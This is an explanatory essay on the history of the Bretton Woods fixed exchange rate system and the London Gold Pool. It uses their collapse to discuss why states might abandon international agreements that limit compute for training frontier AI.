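# What the collapse of fixed exchange rates teaches about building lasting international AI agreements

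## What is a fixed monetary regime, and what is an AI agreement?

A fixed exchange rate is a government's promise to keep its currency at a set price in gold or in another currency. When several governments make such promises to one another under common rules, they form a fixed monetary regime. The best-known modern example is the Bretton Woods system, which delegates from 44 nations drew up in July 1944. Its members fixed their currencies to the US dollar, and the United States fixed the dollar to gold at $35 an ounce. Between 1961 and 1973, the main Western governments spent a great deal of money and diplomatic effort on maintaining those prices, but eventually abandoned them.

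An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would also rest on promises between states. Governments and researchers have discussed limits on the most capable AI systems, or on the computing power used to build them. Such a limit resembles a fixed exchange rate in that each state promises to keep to a number but, because it is sovereign, remains free to stop.

### How a peg works

Economists call the promise a peg and the promised price the parity. Denmark has a peg today. Its central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, aims at a parity of 746.038 kroner per 100 euro and has agreed to keep the rate within 2.25% of it, according to the bank's *Learn about inflation, interest rates and the fixed exchange rate policy*.

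The market price can move away from that rate because firms and investors trade kroner for euro all day. When more of them want to sell kroner than to buy, the krone starts to fall. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Learn about monetary policy instruments* explains that the central bank counters this by buying kroner with foreign currency from its reserves, which are its holdings of foreign currency and gold.

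Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a central bank in Denmark's position holds 10 billion euros, and one day investors try to sell 7.5 billion kroner more than others want to buy. The bank buys the surplus at the parity for about 1 billion euros. The exchange rate holds, and the bank has 9 billion euros left. After nine more such days, it has none, and it cannot create euros or gold to replace them. If investors instead want more kroner, the bank can create them without limit, though it may have to accept some inflation.

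Its second tool is the interest rate. Higher Danish rates make kroner more attractive to hold, but they also make borrowing more expensive for Danish households and firms.

A government that cannot or will not keep defending the parity can change it. Lowering the parity is called a devaluation, and raising it is called a revaluation. In November 1967, Britain devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40. Someone who exchanged £1,000 for $2,800 just before the devaluation could buy back about £1,167 just after it, so anyone who expects a devaluation has a reason to sell the currency beforehand.

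Convertibility is the right to exchange a currency for gold or another currency at the parity. Without it, a parity means little, because a government that forbids most people to trade its currency can declare almost any rate. Much of Europe had roughly this kind of restriction for the first dozen years after World War II.

### The 1944 bargain

The negotiators at Bretton Woods wanted to avoid two problems of the interwar years. One was competitive devaluation, in which each country cheapened its currency to take export sales from its neighbours. The other was the rigidity of the old gold standard, under which a country losing gold had to let wages and prices fall and accept the unemployment that followed. Bordo (1993) notes in *The Bretton Woods International Monetary System* that later research has cast doubt on parts of this diagnosis, but it led the negotiators to choose exchange rates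 that were fixed but could be adjusted when necessary.

The text drew on two rival plans. John Maynard Keynes, for the British Treasury, proposed a world central bank that would lend up to about $26 billion and press both surplus and deficit countries to correct their imbalances. Harry Dexter White, for the US Treasury, proposed a fund of $5 billion and put more weight on stable exchange rates. The United States was the stronger party and expected to be the lender. The final agreement was closer to White's plan and created an International Monetary Fund (IMF) with $8.8 billion.

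The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required each member to declare a parity in gold or dollars and keep its exchange rate within 1% of it. A member could propose a new parity only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles do not define. The Fund had to accept changes that added up to no more than 10% of the original parity. It could object to changes within the next 10%, but had to answer within 72 hours if the member asked. For larger changes it could take longer. It could not refuse a needed change because it disliked the member's domestic policies. These provisions formed an escape clause, a rule that lets a member suspend or alter an obligation under stated conditions without ending the agreement.

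Loans were meant to make the escape clause a last resort. Each member paid a quota into the Fund, normally a quarter in gold and the rest in its own currency. A member short of reserves could then use its own currency to buy other members' currencies from the Fund, in most cases up to a quarter of its quota in any twelve months. The loans were for temporary gaps in payments, and members could not use them to finance a large or lasting outflow of capital, meaning money that crosses borders to be lent or invested rather than to pay for goods. The Articles let members limit such outflows with capital controls, so long as the controls did not obstruct payments for ordinary trade.

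A member that changed its parity over the Fund's objection could lose access to loans and, if the dispute continued, its membership. The first tests were discouraging. In 1948 the Fund cut off France's access to loans for adopting a system of several exchange rates at once, but France was receiving American aid under the Marshall Plan, so the loss had little effect. In September 1949 Britain devalued the pound by 30.5% after giving the Fund 24 hours' notice. Bordo cites the economist Robert Mundell, who took the episode to show that the Fund could not deter a major power from following its own interest.

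Devaluation in the 1949 crisis was so disruptive, and speculators had seen it coming so clearly, that governments became reluctant to use the escape clause at all. From then until 1967, the leading industrial countries changed their parities only a handful of times. The rules still allowed countries to adjust their pegs, but in practice the pegs had become nearly fixed.

### Why it worked fully only from the end of 1958

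For more than a decade the system existed largely on paper. The war had left Europe and Japan with almost no reserves, while the United States held two-thirds of the world's monetary gold. European countries needed dollars for food, fuel and machinery but could not yet export enough to earn them. Hetzel explains in *Launch of the Bretton Woods System* that they therefore kept their wartime exchange controls, and free convertibility at the official parities remained an ideal. The Articles allowed a transition period, which most members prolonged for as long as they could.

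Britain moved early, making the pound convertible for trade and other current payments on 15 July 1947 as a condition of a $3.75 billion American loan. Holders of pounds rushed to exchange them, Britain lost $1 billion of reserves within a month, and the government suspended convertibility on 20 August. The other countries learned from this and waited. Marshall Plan aid of about $13 billion and a joint clearing house for European payments rebuilt trade and reserves, and on 27 December 1958 eight countries declared their currencies convertible for current payments.

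How long the Bretton Woods regime lasted depends on what one counts as the regime. According to a review from the Carnegie Endowment, the first major study of Bretton Woods pronounced it dead by 1949, whereas a leading present-day scholar holds that it began only in the late 1950s. Bordo reckons that it operated as intended for twelve years, until the US decided in August 1971 to stop selling gold to foreign governments. The figure drops to nine if the end came in March 1968, when the Gold Pool, a group of central banks that had held down the market price of gold, failed. The system collapsed even though prices and output in the seven largest industrial economies were steadier between 1959 and 1970 than under any other monetary regime since 1881. Bordo allows that a lack of major shocks may explain part of this steadiness.

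### The member with no exchange rate to defend

The United States held a special place, partly because of arithmetic. In January 1969, Germany held the mark at 4 to the dollar and Britain held the pound at $2.40, so a pound was worth 9.60 marks. Those two governments had set all three exchange rates, which left none for the United States to set. In general, N currencies have only N–1 independent exchange rates, as Obstfeld points out in *From the Postwar World Economy to the Modern World Economy, 1973–2023*, and the dollar was the Nth currency.

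The rules had room for this. A member that freely bought and sold gold at the official price counted as having met its exchange-rate duty, and only the United States did so. Its promise was to give foreign governments an ounce of gold for every $35 they presented. (American citizens had no such right; US law had made it a crime for them to hold gold since 1933.)

This arrangement left the United States free to set its interest rates for its own purposes, as long as foreign governments did not cash in too many of their dollars. The drawback was that the United States could not devalue the dollar against other members' currencies by itself, because those members set the exchange rates. And since every other currency was pegged to the dollar, American inflation spread to countries that had no say in it. A member in this position is usually called a hegemon, the strongest member of a regime,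 on whose conduct the regime depends.

### Why the others lost control of their interest rates

For every other member, a peg conflicted with two things that governments also want: free movement of capital, and an interest rate suited to conditions at home. A country can have any two of the three. *A Tale of Two Trilemmas* gives the proof in a few lines, and it starts from how investors compare deposits in two currencies. If they can move money freely and care only about the return, they will hold both currencies only when

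home interest rate = foreign interest rate + expected yearly fall in the home currency.

If investors trust the peg, they expect no fall in the currency, so the last term is zero and the two interest rates must be equal. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Fixed Exchange Rates and the Trilemma* applies this to Denmark, whose central bank has to match the rate that the European Central Bank sets for the euro.

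Suppose euro deposits pay 3%, Denmark is in recession, and the Danish central bank cuts its rate to 2% to help employers. Investors sell kroner and buy euros to earn the extra percentage point. To hold the krone's peg to the euro, the central bank must buy those kroner with its reserves, and investors keep selling for as long as the gap remains. Eventually the bank must raise its rate back to 3%, restrict the outflow of capital, or abandon the peg. Denmark has chosen to keep the peg. Danmarks Nationalbank (2014) states that it uses monetary policy only to keep the krone stable and does not take the Danish business cycle into account.

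By the same equation, if investors come to expect a 1% devaluation within a month, the annualized home interest rate must rise by roughly 12 percentage points to persuade them to keep holding the currency.

Unlike Denmark, the founders of Bretton Woods gave up free capital movement, because they wanted both pegs and the freedom for governments to pursue full employment. That worked while capital controls were tight, but traders found ways round them. When a devaluation of the pound seemed likely, British importers paid their foreign bills early and foreign customers paid their British bills late, which amounted to selling pounds. The text of the agreement stayed much the same while the controls it relied on became less effective. Obstfeld (1991), in *The Adjustment Mechanism*, argues that capital markets grew steadily more efficient in the 1960s and that this undermined the regime, because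 governments would not put the peg ahead of their other aims.

### Frontier AI and a compute cap

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers produce these models in training runs, in which computers pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute means the chips and processing involved, and a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

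The totals have risen fast. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the language model GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ operations and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. A run of that size would take 25,000 chips about 116 days if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

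Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it before a model is trained, whereas they often learn what the model can do only after its training or even its release. Large data centres are also expensive, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. The chips come through a narrow supply chain in which many steps depend on one to three companies. Belfield acknowledges that the case for regulating compute assumes capability will keep depending mainly on the amount of compute. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

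A threshold like the one just mentioned only triggers reporting and tests. A compute cap, by contrast, is an agreed limit on how many operations anyone may use to train a model, or on how many chips a party may run unmonitored.

Under an agreement to limit frontier AI, each member would have to keep every developer on its territory, including its own military and intelligence services, below the agreed limit. Members would also have to report their large data centres and training runs and accept verification, meaning checks that let the other parties confirm the reports are true. They would have to keep meeting these obligations even in years when a bigger model looked valuable or when they suspected a rival of building one.

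States tend to sign such promises when they look easy to keep, and the sacrifices come later. Britain imposed an austerity programme in July 1966 to hold the pound at $2.80, but devalued sixteen months later anyway. A party to a compute cap would have to forgo a model it could otherwise have built. The IMF could withhold loans, but it could not make Britain or the United States keep a parity, and no existing body could make a major power keep to a compute cap. Obstfeld concluded that Bretton Woods collapsed because its rules did not match the incentives of some of its major members. What keeps a promise between states in force once it becomes hard to keep?

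## Why did the Gold Pool work for six years and then fail in four months?

From November 1961 to March 1968, the central banks of the Gold Pool shared the cost of keeping gold close to $35 an ounce on the London market. For six years the arrangement cost its eight members little and often made them a profit. Then Britain devalued the pound, investors rushed to buy gold, and the Pool closed within four months. Economists still dispute whether the members let one another down or whether a British crisis overwhelmed a scheme that was working.

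### A second price for gold

Foreign central banks bought gold at $35 an ounce through a facility at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that officials called the gold window. Private buyers could buy at the market price in London, where the gold market reopened in 1954. A London price well above $35 suggested that buyers expected the United States to devalue the dollar. It also tempted any central bank that held dollars to buy gold at the window and resell it in London at a profit.

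In October 1960 the London gold price briefly reached $40 an ounce. Naef (2022), in *The Gold Pool*, quotes a London dealer who attributed the rush to a belief that John F. Kennedy would win the presidential election, bring more inflation and devalue the dollar. Using the dealer's estimates, Naef puts private Americans' share of the sales during the run at 29% to 47%. In January 1961 the US government extended its ban on private gold holdings to gold kept abroad.

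The Bank of England sold gold to bring the price down, with support from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The two institutions did not fully trust each other. In February 1961 the Federal Reserve asked which central banks were trading gold in London, but the Bank of England declined to discuss its customers' business. The Bank also handled South Africa's gold sales and feared losing them to Zurich if it revealed too much. When demand surged again that summer, US officials decided they could not bear the cost alone.

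### What the eight central banks agreed

France proposed joint intervention in late 1960, but Britain and the United States opposed it. The United States made a similar proposal a year later. According to Bordo, Monnet and Naef (2017), in *The Gold Pool (1961-1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods System*, French officials feared that Britain and the United States would rely on other countries' gold instead of correcting their payments deficits (they were paying out more abroad than they took in). Guillaume Guindey, head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, where central bankers met, told the Bank of France that cooperation would strengthen monetary discipline in the deficit countries, but nothing in the arrangement required such discipline.

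Each European member named the amount of gold it would supply, and the United States matched the total, creating a fund of $270 million. Germany provided 11% of the fund, Britain, Italy and France 9% each, and Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium 4% each. The Bank of England bought and sold gold for all the members, who divided gains and losses by quota. At first the Pool only sold gold, to hold the price down. From February 1962 it also bought gold when the price was low and offered it to the members.

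The cost of moving gold determined the limits on the price. A central bank paid $35 an ounce at the window plus a charge of 0.25%, or just under $35.09. Shipping the gold to London raised the cost to about $35.20. Above that price, central banks could profit by buying gold at the window and selling it in London, so the Pool made $35.20 its ceiling. It bought gold at about $35.08 or below. Between the two prices, the Bank of England's dealers used their own judgement.

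Members promised not to buy gold in London on their own account. The promise was fairly easy to check, because the Bank of England generally knew who was buying. But a member could still use the gold window to recover from the United States the gold it had just supplied to the Pool. The Pool had no formal treaty and no penalty for leaving, and its members accepted no rules on their budgets, interest rates or exchange rates. They regarded the scheme as an experiment they could end at any time.

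### Profits, then losses

The Pool's early years were easy. From late 1962 until the autumn of 1964 the London price averaged $35.08. Poor harvests forced the Soviet Union to sell gold to pay for imported grain, and new American measures, including a tax on capital outflows, probably helped to calm the market. Between 1962 and 1965 the Pool's gold purchases exceeded its sales by $1,437 million. Members sometimes declined their share because they thought they already had enough gold.

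The turn came in September and October 1964. The pound had fallen to a three-year low, and after the Labour Party won the British election, investors grew more doubtful that Britain could hold it at $2.80. The pound's weakness threatened the dollar too, though it might have been expected to make the dollar more attractive. The pound was the second most important reserve currency, making up roughly a quarter of the world's foreign exchange reserves, and American officials saw it as the dollar's first line of defence. If Britain broke its promise to hold the pound's value, holders of dollars would wonder whether the United States might break its promise as well.

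The Bank of England kept the Pool's losses small by letting the gold price drift upward, but by the summer of 1966 the price was close to $35.20. From then on the Pool had to sell whatever the market demanded at that price. In September the members raised the limit on the Pool's sales for the first time, from $270 million to $320 million.

France had meanwhile begun to use the gold window heavily. On 4 February 1965 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would convert its surplus dollars into gold, and he recommended a return to the gold standard to restrain American money creation. *Global Imbalances and the Lessons of Bretton Woods* (Eichengreen, 2004) reports that France bought $884 million of gold from the United States that year and $601 million in 1966. Both purchases exceeded the total increase in its reserves, so France was also converting dollars it already held. France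 then stopped buying, which Monnet attributes to the policy's failure, since other governments had rejected a French plan for a new reserve asset tied to gold. *The 1967 Devaluation and the Fall of the Gold Pool* (Naef, 2022) suggests that France more likely stopped because it had run out of dollars to convert.

In June 1967 the members proposed to raise the limit again, from $370 million to $420 million. An internal Bank of France note of 8 June advised against supporting "without limit" a monetary system France considered unsatisfactory, but warned that a public exit would be too hostile toward France's Western allies. Three days later the Bank of France privately told the other members that it would not share losses beyond the earlier limits. This capped its exposure at roughly $30 million. Traders did not know about the decision.

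### The run on gold

Britain devalued the pound on Saturday 18 November 1967. The London gold market stayed closed on Monday, when news leaked in Paris that France had stopped contributing to the Pool. After trading resumed on Tuesday, the Bank of England sold $15 million of gold that day, $59 million on Wednesday, $93 million on Thursday and $127 million on Friday. Its average daily sale before the crisis had been $3.3 million. In those four days the Pool sold more than its original limit of $270 million.

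American officials made matters worse. Henry Fowler, the Treasury Secretary, remarked that the dollar was now "in the front line", and newspapers repeated the phrase for days. On 26 November the seven members still contributing issued a joint statement in support of the $35 price, and by the 29th sales had returned to normal levels. The relief did not last. Bordo and colleagues reconstructed the Pool's monthly sales from the Bank of England's dealing reports and its limits from French records:

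| Month | Net gold sales ($ million) | Limit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | 26.6 | 420 |
| July | 56.7 | 470 |
| August | –5.6 (a net purchase) | 470 |
| September | 11.2 | 470 |
| October | 64.4 | 520 |
| November | 386.7 | 1,370 |
| December | 306.5 | 1,370 |
| January 1968 | 73.5 | 1,370 |
| February | 53.5 | 2,570 |
| March | 492.0 | 2,570 |

January was calm after President Lyndon Johnson announced new capital controls. In late February the pound weakened again, and a US senator, Jacob Javits, publicly called for the Pool to stop operating. Central bankers meeting in Basel in March agreed to back the Pool with another $500 million and hold a further $500 million in reserve. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, warned the president that at the current rate this would last only days. His note of 14 March, in *Memoranda on the Gold Pool, 1968* (Rostow, 1968), put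 that day's loss at $372 million and the next day's at perhaps $1 billion. He also saw drawbacks to closing the market, because the United States would be the first to give up and speculators would take the closure as a sign that the official price was about to rise.

Johnson chose to close it. At Washington's request, Britain shut the London gold market on 15 March, and the Pool never operated again.

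The table shows the timing of the losses more reliably than their size. Its last five months add up to only about $1.3 billion. Charles Coombs, who managed the American side of the Pool, reported to the Federal Open Market Committee (1968), which sets US monetary policy. He said the Pool had sold $3 billion of gold between the devaluation and the closure, of which the American share was $2.2 billion. A BIS summary puts the Pool's deficit from the end of 1965 to March 1968 at $3.7 billion, which fits Coombs's figure better. The dealing reports probably miss a large part of the sales.

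### Who took the American gold?

Records of purchases at the gold window are the best evidence against blaming France for the collapse, as many accounts did for decades. The New York Fed still withholds these records, but Bordo and colleagues found quarterly figures in the archives of the BIS and the Bank of France.

France bought no gold at the window in 1967. The largest buyer in the last quarter of that year was the Bank of England, acting for the Pool to replace gold that the Pool had sold to private buyers in London. Its purchases accounted for three-quarters of the fall in American gold reserves that quarter. Over 1967 and 1968, the Pool took $1,714 million from US reserves. France added $600 million to them, because it had to sell gold for dollars to defend the franc after the unrest of May 1968.

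In late 1967 the Bank of Algeria bought $150 million of American gold, and US officials assumed that France was behind the purchase. Private minutes of the Bank of France describe it as an independent Algerian decision and record the bank's governor complaining that anyone could suspect otherwise. The governor had an interest in denying French involvement, but he was speaking to colleagues in a closed meeting.

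The window records are quarterly, and the last quarter of 1966 is missing. They show that Italy bought gold in early 1968, but not whether it bought before or after the Pool closed. Coombs's report partly fills this gap. It states that in March Italy and Belgium had replaced their share of the Pool's losses by buying gold from the US Treasury, so at least two members passed some of their losses back to the United States.

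### What the regressions can establish

Bordo and colleagues argue that the trouble came from contagion, the spread of lost confidence from the pound to the dollar. To test this they used regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with others. Their daily test has the form

London gold price today = a + b × previous day's forward pound + error.

The forward pound is the dollar price traders agree on today for pounds delivered in three months. It measures confidence better than the ordinary exchange rate because the Bank of England intervened less in the forward market.

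The sign of b matters most. If investors were only losing faith in the dollar, both gold and the pound should rise in dollar terms, and b would be positive. A negative b means that the dollar price of gold rose when the pound was weak, as we would expect from contagion. The estimate is +0.64 from January 1961 to October 1964 and –0.89 from September 1964 to November 1967. Over the whole period up to the devaluation it is –0.58, so a fall in the forward pound from $2.80 to $2.75 went with a rise of about three cents in the gold price.

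The change of sign in 1964 is good evidence that traders had begun to link the two currencies three years before the devaluation. But the link explains little of the daily movement in the gold price. The regression accounts for only 1% of the variation over the whole period before the devaluation, and for 12% after September 1964, when it also includes a steady upward trend. One reason is that the Pool was managing the price, so pressure on gold often appeared in the Pool's sales instead.

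The monthly regressions therefore model those sales using the previous month's forward pound, US inflation, the US budget deficit and the growth of American and French gold reserves. In the 72 months before the devaluation, a one-cent fall in the forward pound was associated with about $3.6 million of extra sales a month, and a one-point rise in US inflation with about $19 million. Larger deficits were also associated with larger sales. The growth of French gold reserves had no detectable effect. When the sample includes the five months of the crisis, the effect of the pound more than doubles and that of the deficit rises fivefold.

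These results show which pressures moved together and in what order, but not whether one caused another, because a third event may have driven both. The Six-Day War of June 1967, for example, both frightened gold buyers and hurt British trade by closing the Suez Canal. The larger effects in the full sample depend heavily on five extreme months, for which the dealing reports may omit more than half of the sales. The full-sample estimate for US inflation is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

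The regression is weak evidence that French gold purchases did not harm the Pool. French purchases could most directly have harmed it by shrinking the American gold stock and so making the $35 promise less believable, but the regression holds the growth of that stock constant. It therefore tests only whether French buying mattered in some other way. The window records and the dates are stronger evidence.

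### Contagion or free-riding?

Eichengreen compares the Pool to a cartel. All the members gained from a stable gold price, but each had an incentive to free-ride by letting the others pay for it. Each central bank also knew that the United States might stop exchanging dollars for gold. A bank that had held on to its dollars instead of converting them early would then be left with a currency that might lose value.

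The Pool shared the cost of selling gold in London but did not remove this temptation. Eichengreen finds that even in the Pool's best years the other members supplied barely more than a third of the gold it sold, although their quotas totalled half. As a group they added to their gold reserves, while the United States sold roughly matching amounts outside the Pool. The Pool also had no mechanism to bring the market price back to $35, so members could not know when their payments would end.

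Free-riding was expensive for the United States. American gold reserves fell by about $4.2 billion between 1965 and March 1968. Bordo and colleagues attribute 44% of that fall to the American half of the Pool's losses. French purchases in 1965 and 1966 equaled another 36% of the fall, based on Eichengreen's figures.

The timing, however, is hard to explain by free-riding. The Pool survived 1965, the year of France's largest purchases and of de Gaulle's speech. The Pool's net losses were $18.2 million in the three months before the speech and $19.2 million in the three months after. France stopped contributing in June 1967, but its share would have covered less than a day's sales at the height of the crisis. The change in November came from private buyers, whose demand rose within days of the devaluation.

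Contagion is therefore the better explanation of why the Pool failed when it did, but it is incomplete without the rise in US inflation that began in 1965. Bordo and colleagues call American inflationary policy a necessary condition and Britain's devaluation the trigger. The economist Harry Johnson similarly suggested in 1968 that a British devaluation in 1964 or 1965 might not have set off a run on gold, because the dollar did not yet look overvalued. This is plausible, but it rests on historical judgement rather than comparison, because Britain devalued only once in the Pool's lifetime.

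Free-riding helps to explain why the members did not hold out for longer. By March 1968 the United States was bearing nearly three-quarters of the losses, according to Coombs's figures, and two of its partners were reclaiming their share from the US Treasury. The European central banks were glad to stop. The Italian and Belgian governors had suggested separating the official and private gold markets as early as December 1967.

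The two accounts also agree that the Pool could sell gold to anyone who doubted the $35 promise but could not remove the reasons for doubt. In an article for VoxEU, Bordo, Monnet and Naef conclude that the Pool only delayed adjustments that Britain and the United States were unwilling to make. France had asked for tighter American monetary policy as a condition of staying in.

### Secrecy and the rising limit

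The members meant to keep the Pool secret, but a Swiss newspaper revealed it in March 1962. Naef thinks the publicity probably helped, since few speculators would bet against all the main Western central banks at once. But the gold price barely reacted. The Bank of England had already been defending the price with $1.3 billion of its own reserves and American support, and the Pool's $270 million was small by comparison.

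The Pool kept its quotas, its daily operations and each country's losses secret throughout. This let the dealers trade without showing speculators how much gold they had left, and it let France stop contributing in June 1967 without starting a panic. But any insider could reveal the French exit, a damaging fact, and the news came out two days after the pound was devalued. It is uncertain how much harm this did, because the London market was closed that Monday and news of the devaluation and the French exit reached it together. The *Wall Street Journal* had also warned, the day before the devaluation, that a fall in the pound would put the dollar under pressure.

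Raising the limit kept the Pool operating, since it would otherwise have run out of authority to sell gold within a week of the devaluation. The London price never went above $35.20 while the Pool operated. But the increases also enlarged the commitment that members had made. In 1961 France had accepted a possible loss of $25 million. By February 1968 a 9% share of the limit would have come to $231 million, and there was no reason to think the limit would stop rising. Each increase required the members to decide again whether to continue, and at one of those decisions France withdrew. Because the limits were secret, raising them also did nothing to reassure the public.

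### Two prices for gold

The governors of the seven contributing central banks met in Washington on 16 and 17 March 1968. France was not among them. Their agreement, published in the World Gold Council's *Washington Communique* (1968), created what became known as the two-tier gold market. Central banks would keep trading gold with one another at $35 an ounce, but they would stop buying and selling it privately, and the market would set the private price.

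Before March 1968, speculators who bought gold in London were indirectly drawing down official reserves, and this ruined the Pool. Afterwards, their purchases only raised the private price. The governors also agreed not to sell gold to any central bank that wanted to replace gold it had sold privately. This stopped Pool members from recovering their contributions from the United States, as they had done before.

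The London market reopened on 1 April, and the private price stayed under control. It fell in 1969, as South Africa, the largest producer, sold more gold and private hoarders still held large stocks. Eichengreen points out that a gap between the private and official prices could still tempt central banks to convert their dollars into gold, because those dollars might one day buy less gold than the official price promised. The United States pressed them hard not to convert. It no longer had to supply gold to speculators, but its promise to convert dollars at the official price now depended on the restraint of foreign central banks.

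## Why did the United States stop keeping its promise on gold?

After March 1968 the United States still promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. President Richard Nixon suspended that promise on 15 August 1971, and by March 1973 the other major governments had stopped fixing their currencies to the dollar. Some economists think the promise was bound to fail because the world needed more dollars than American gold could back. Others blame the inflation that followed a change in American policy around 1965. The gold shortage made the promise fragile, but inflation better explains why it failed when it did. Domestic politics helps explain why Washington did so little to save it.

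### Triffin's dilemma

The economist Robert Triffin described in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1960) how the supply of new gold could not keep up with central banks' demand for reserves. As world trade grew, they wanted larger reserves to cover larger gaps in their payments. The official price of gold had stayed at $35 an ounce since 1934 while other prices rose, which discouraged mining and made gold cheap for private buyers.

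Dollars filled the gap. Foreigners accumulate dollars when the United States pays out more abroad than it takes in, as it did in most years from 1958. It usually ran a trade surplus, but its investment and aid abroad exceeded that surplus.

Each dollar a foreign central bank added to its reserves was a claim on American gold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States holds $20 billion of gold against $10 billion of foreign claims. If the claims grow by 7% a year and the gold stock stays the same, the claims exceed the gold after just over ten years. From then on the United States cannot pay every holder in gold, so each has a reason to convert its dollars before the others do.

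The United States could prevent this by ending its deficit, but that would cut off the supply of new reserves. Countries competing for scarce reserves might raise interest rates and cut spending, as they had in the 1930s. This choice between weakening the gold promise and leaving the world short of reserves is known as Triffin's dilemma. Triffin wanted to resolve it by turning the IMF into a world central bank that could create reserves itself.

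Foreign claims on American gold outgrew the gold stock at about the time Triffin wrote. Bordo finds that total foreign claims had reached the value of the stock by 1959, and that the claims of foreign monetary authorities alone had passed it by 1964. Eichengreen (1993), in *Epilogue*, gives 1960 and 1963. By either estimate, the United States kept its gold window open for seven or eight years after it could no longer pay all the official holders at once.

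### The United States as a bank

In 1966, Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant argued the minority view that the United States was acting as a bank for the rest of the world. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, lends the money for years, and keeps only a little cash. European savers wanted assets they could sell quickly, while European companies wanted long-term loans. American markets were larger and cheaper than European ones, so Europeans placed short-term money in the United States and borrowed long-term there. On this view, the American deficit measured demand for a useful service, and there was no need to eliminate it.

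*The Collapse of the Bretton Woods Fixed Exchange Rate System* (Garber, 1993) supports part of this argument with a model of the gold market. In the model, as long as people expect stable prices, the ratio of gold to dollar claims can keep falling without giving anyone a reason to attack the dollar. Garber also questions why officials counted only foreign claims, since Americans held far more money than foreigners did and could have moved it abroad to use against the dollar.

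The comparison with a bank is imperfect. When depositors panic, a bank can borrow from a central bank, which can create as much of the national currency as it likes, but nobody could create gold for the United States. The arrangement therefore relied on foreigners being willing to hold dollars, which they would be only while the dollar kept its value.

### Inflation after 1965

The United States kept its promise on gold until 1965. *U.S. Policy in the Bretton Woods Era* (Meltzer, 1991) reports that US consumer prices rose by between 0.75% and 2% a year until then, generally more slowly than prices abroad. The US money supply then began to grow faster, partly to finance the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and inflation then rose.

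Fixed exchange rates spread the effects of American money growth to other countries. When the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, bought unwanted dollars to keep the mark at its fixed rate, it paid with newly created marks. German money growth nearly doubled to 12% in 1971, and inflation rose from 1.8% in 1969 to 5.3% in 1971. Bordo cites regressions by Michael Darby, James Lothian and colleagues which found that American money growth did not respond to changes in US reserves but did affect money growth in seven other large economies, with delays of up to four years.

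Garber concludes that the basic system would have survived if American policy had been less inflationary. Eichengreen disagrees, arguing that if the United States had created less money, fewer dollars would have gone abroad, and other countries, short of reserves, would have tightened their own policies to attract dollars. American goods would then have gained no advantage over foreign ones, the American deficit would have remained, and the run on the dollar would have come no later than 1971. Eichengreen adds that the most common measure of the money supply grew more slowly in the United States than in the other large economies throughout the 1960s.

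That comparison is less favourable to the United States than it looks, because foreign central banks created some of their money by buying dollars. A better measure is the credit each central bank created at home. *I Don't Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) estimates that this credit grew about 4% a year faster than the economy in the United States from 1964 to 1973. In Germany and Japan, over slightly shorter periods, it grew over 1% a year slower than the economy.

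Eichengreen's argument also assumes that other countries were desperate for reserves. This was plausible in 1960, but by 1971 Germany and Japan were receiving more dollars than they wanted. Inflation therefore seems to explain the timing better, although a panic could still have broken the gold promise even if the dollar had been stable.

### From the two-tier market to floating rates

Well before 1968, the United States had begun asking its allies not to convert dollars into gold. In March 1967 Karl Blessing, president of the Bundesbank, assured the chairman of the Federal Reserve in writing that his bank would continue to refrain from buying American gold. West Germany depended on American troops for its defence, and the letter came during negotiations over who should pay for them. After the Gold Pool closed, the United States kept the gold window open on the understanding that few would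 use it.

Exchange rates within Europe were also under strain. In November 1968 investors moved money from France to Germany, expecting the franc to fall and the mark to rise. Neither government would change its exchange rate, so Germany changed its taxes on imports and exports instead, which had about the same effect as a 4% revaluation. This compromise lasted until August 1969, when France devalued by 11.1%. Germany revalued by 9.3% that autumn.

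In 1968 and 1969, tight credit in the United States led American banks to borrow heavily abroad, which hid the dollar's weakness. When American interest rates fell in 1970, the banks repaid these loans and dollars flowed out of the country. The payments deficit reached $9 billion in 1970 and, according to Bordo's figures, $30 billion by August 1971.

Germany gave way first. The Bundesbank bought about $2 billion in the first quarter of 1971 and another $1 billion in April. It bought $1 billion more on 3 and 4 May, and another $1 billion in the first 40 minutes of trading on 5 May, and then stopped buying. When the market reopened on 10 May, Germany let the mark float, meaning the market set its price. The Netherlands floated its currency too.

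In early August, France and Britain indicated that they intended to convert dollars into gold. Nixon and his advisers met at Camp David on the weekend of 13 to 15 August, and on Sunday evening he announced that the United States would suspend conversion "temporarily". He also froze wages and prices for 90 days, proposed tax cuts and imposed a 10% surcharge on imports. The surcharge, which was meant to force other countries to revalue their currencies, covered only about half of American imports and lasted four months.

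Bordo writes that the British and French decisions forced the Americans to act. Truman (2017) argues in *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System* that nothing forced them to close the gold window that day, and that they did so to protect a programme of economic stimulus that would have weakened the dollar further. The two accounts can be reconciled. The United States could not have paid every official claim in gold, but it was forced to act only because it had already ruled out raising interest rates or openly devaluing, either of which it could have done before the claims arrived.

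Japan tried to keep the yen's fixed exchange rate after the announcement. Its central bank bought $4 billion in two weeks, as much as in the previous seven months, and then let the yen float.

On 18 December 1971, the Group of Ten leading industrial countries agreed on new fixed exchange rates at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. The United States raised the official gold price to $38 an ounce, and the dollar fell by about 10% on average against other currencies. Nixon called the agreement "the most significant monetary agreement in the history of the world". But a month earlier his Treasury Secretary, John Connally, had reportedly told European ministers that the dollar "is our currency, but it's your problem". After the agreement, the United States did not resume selling gold or commit to supporting the dollar.

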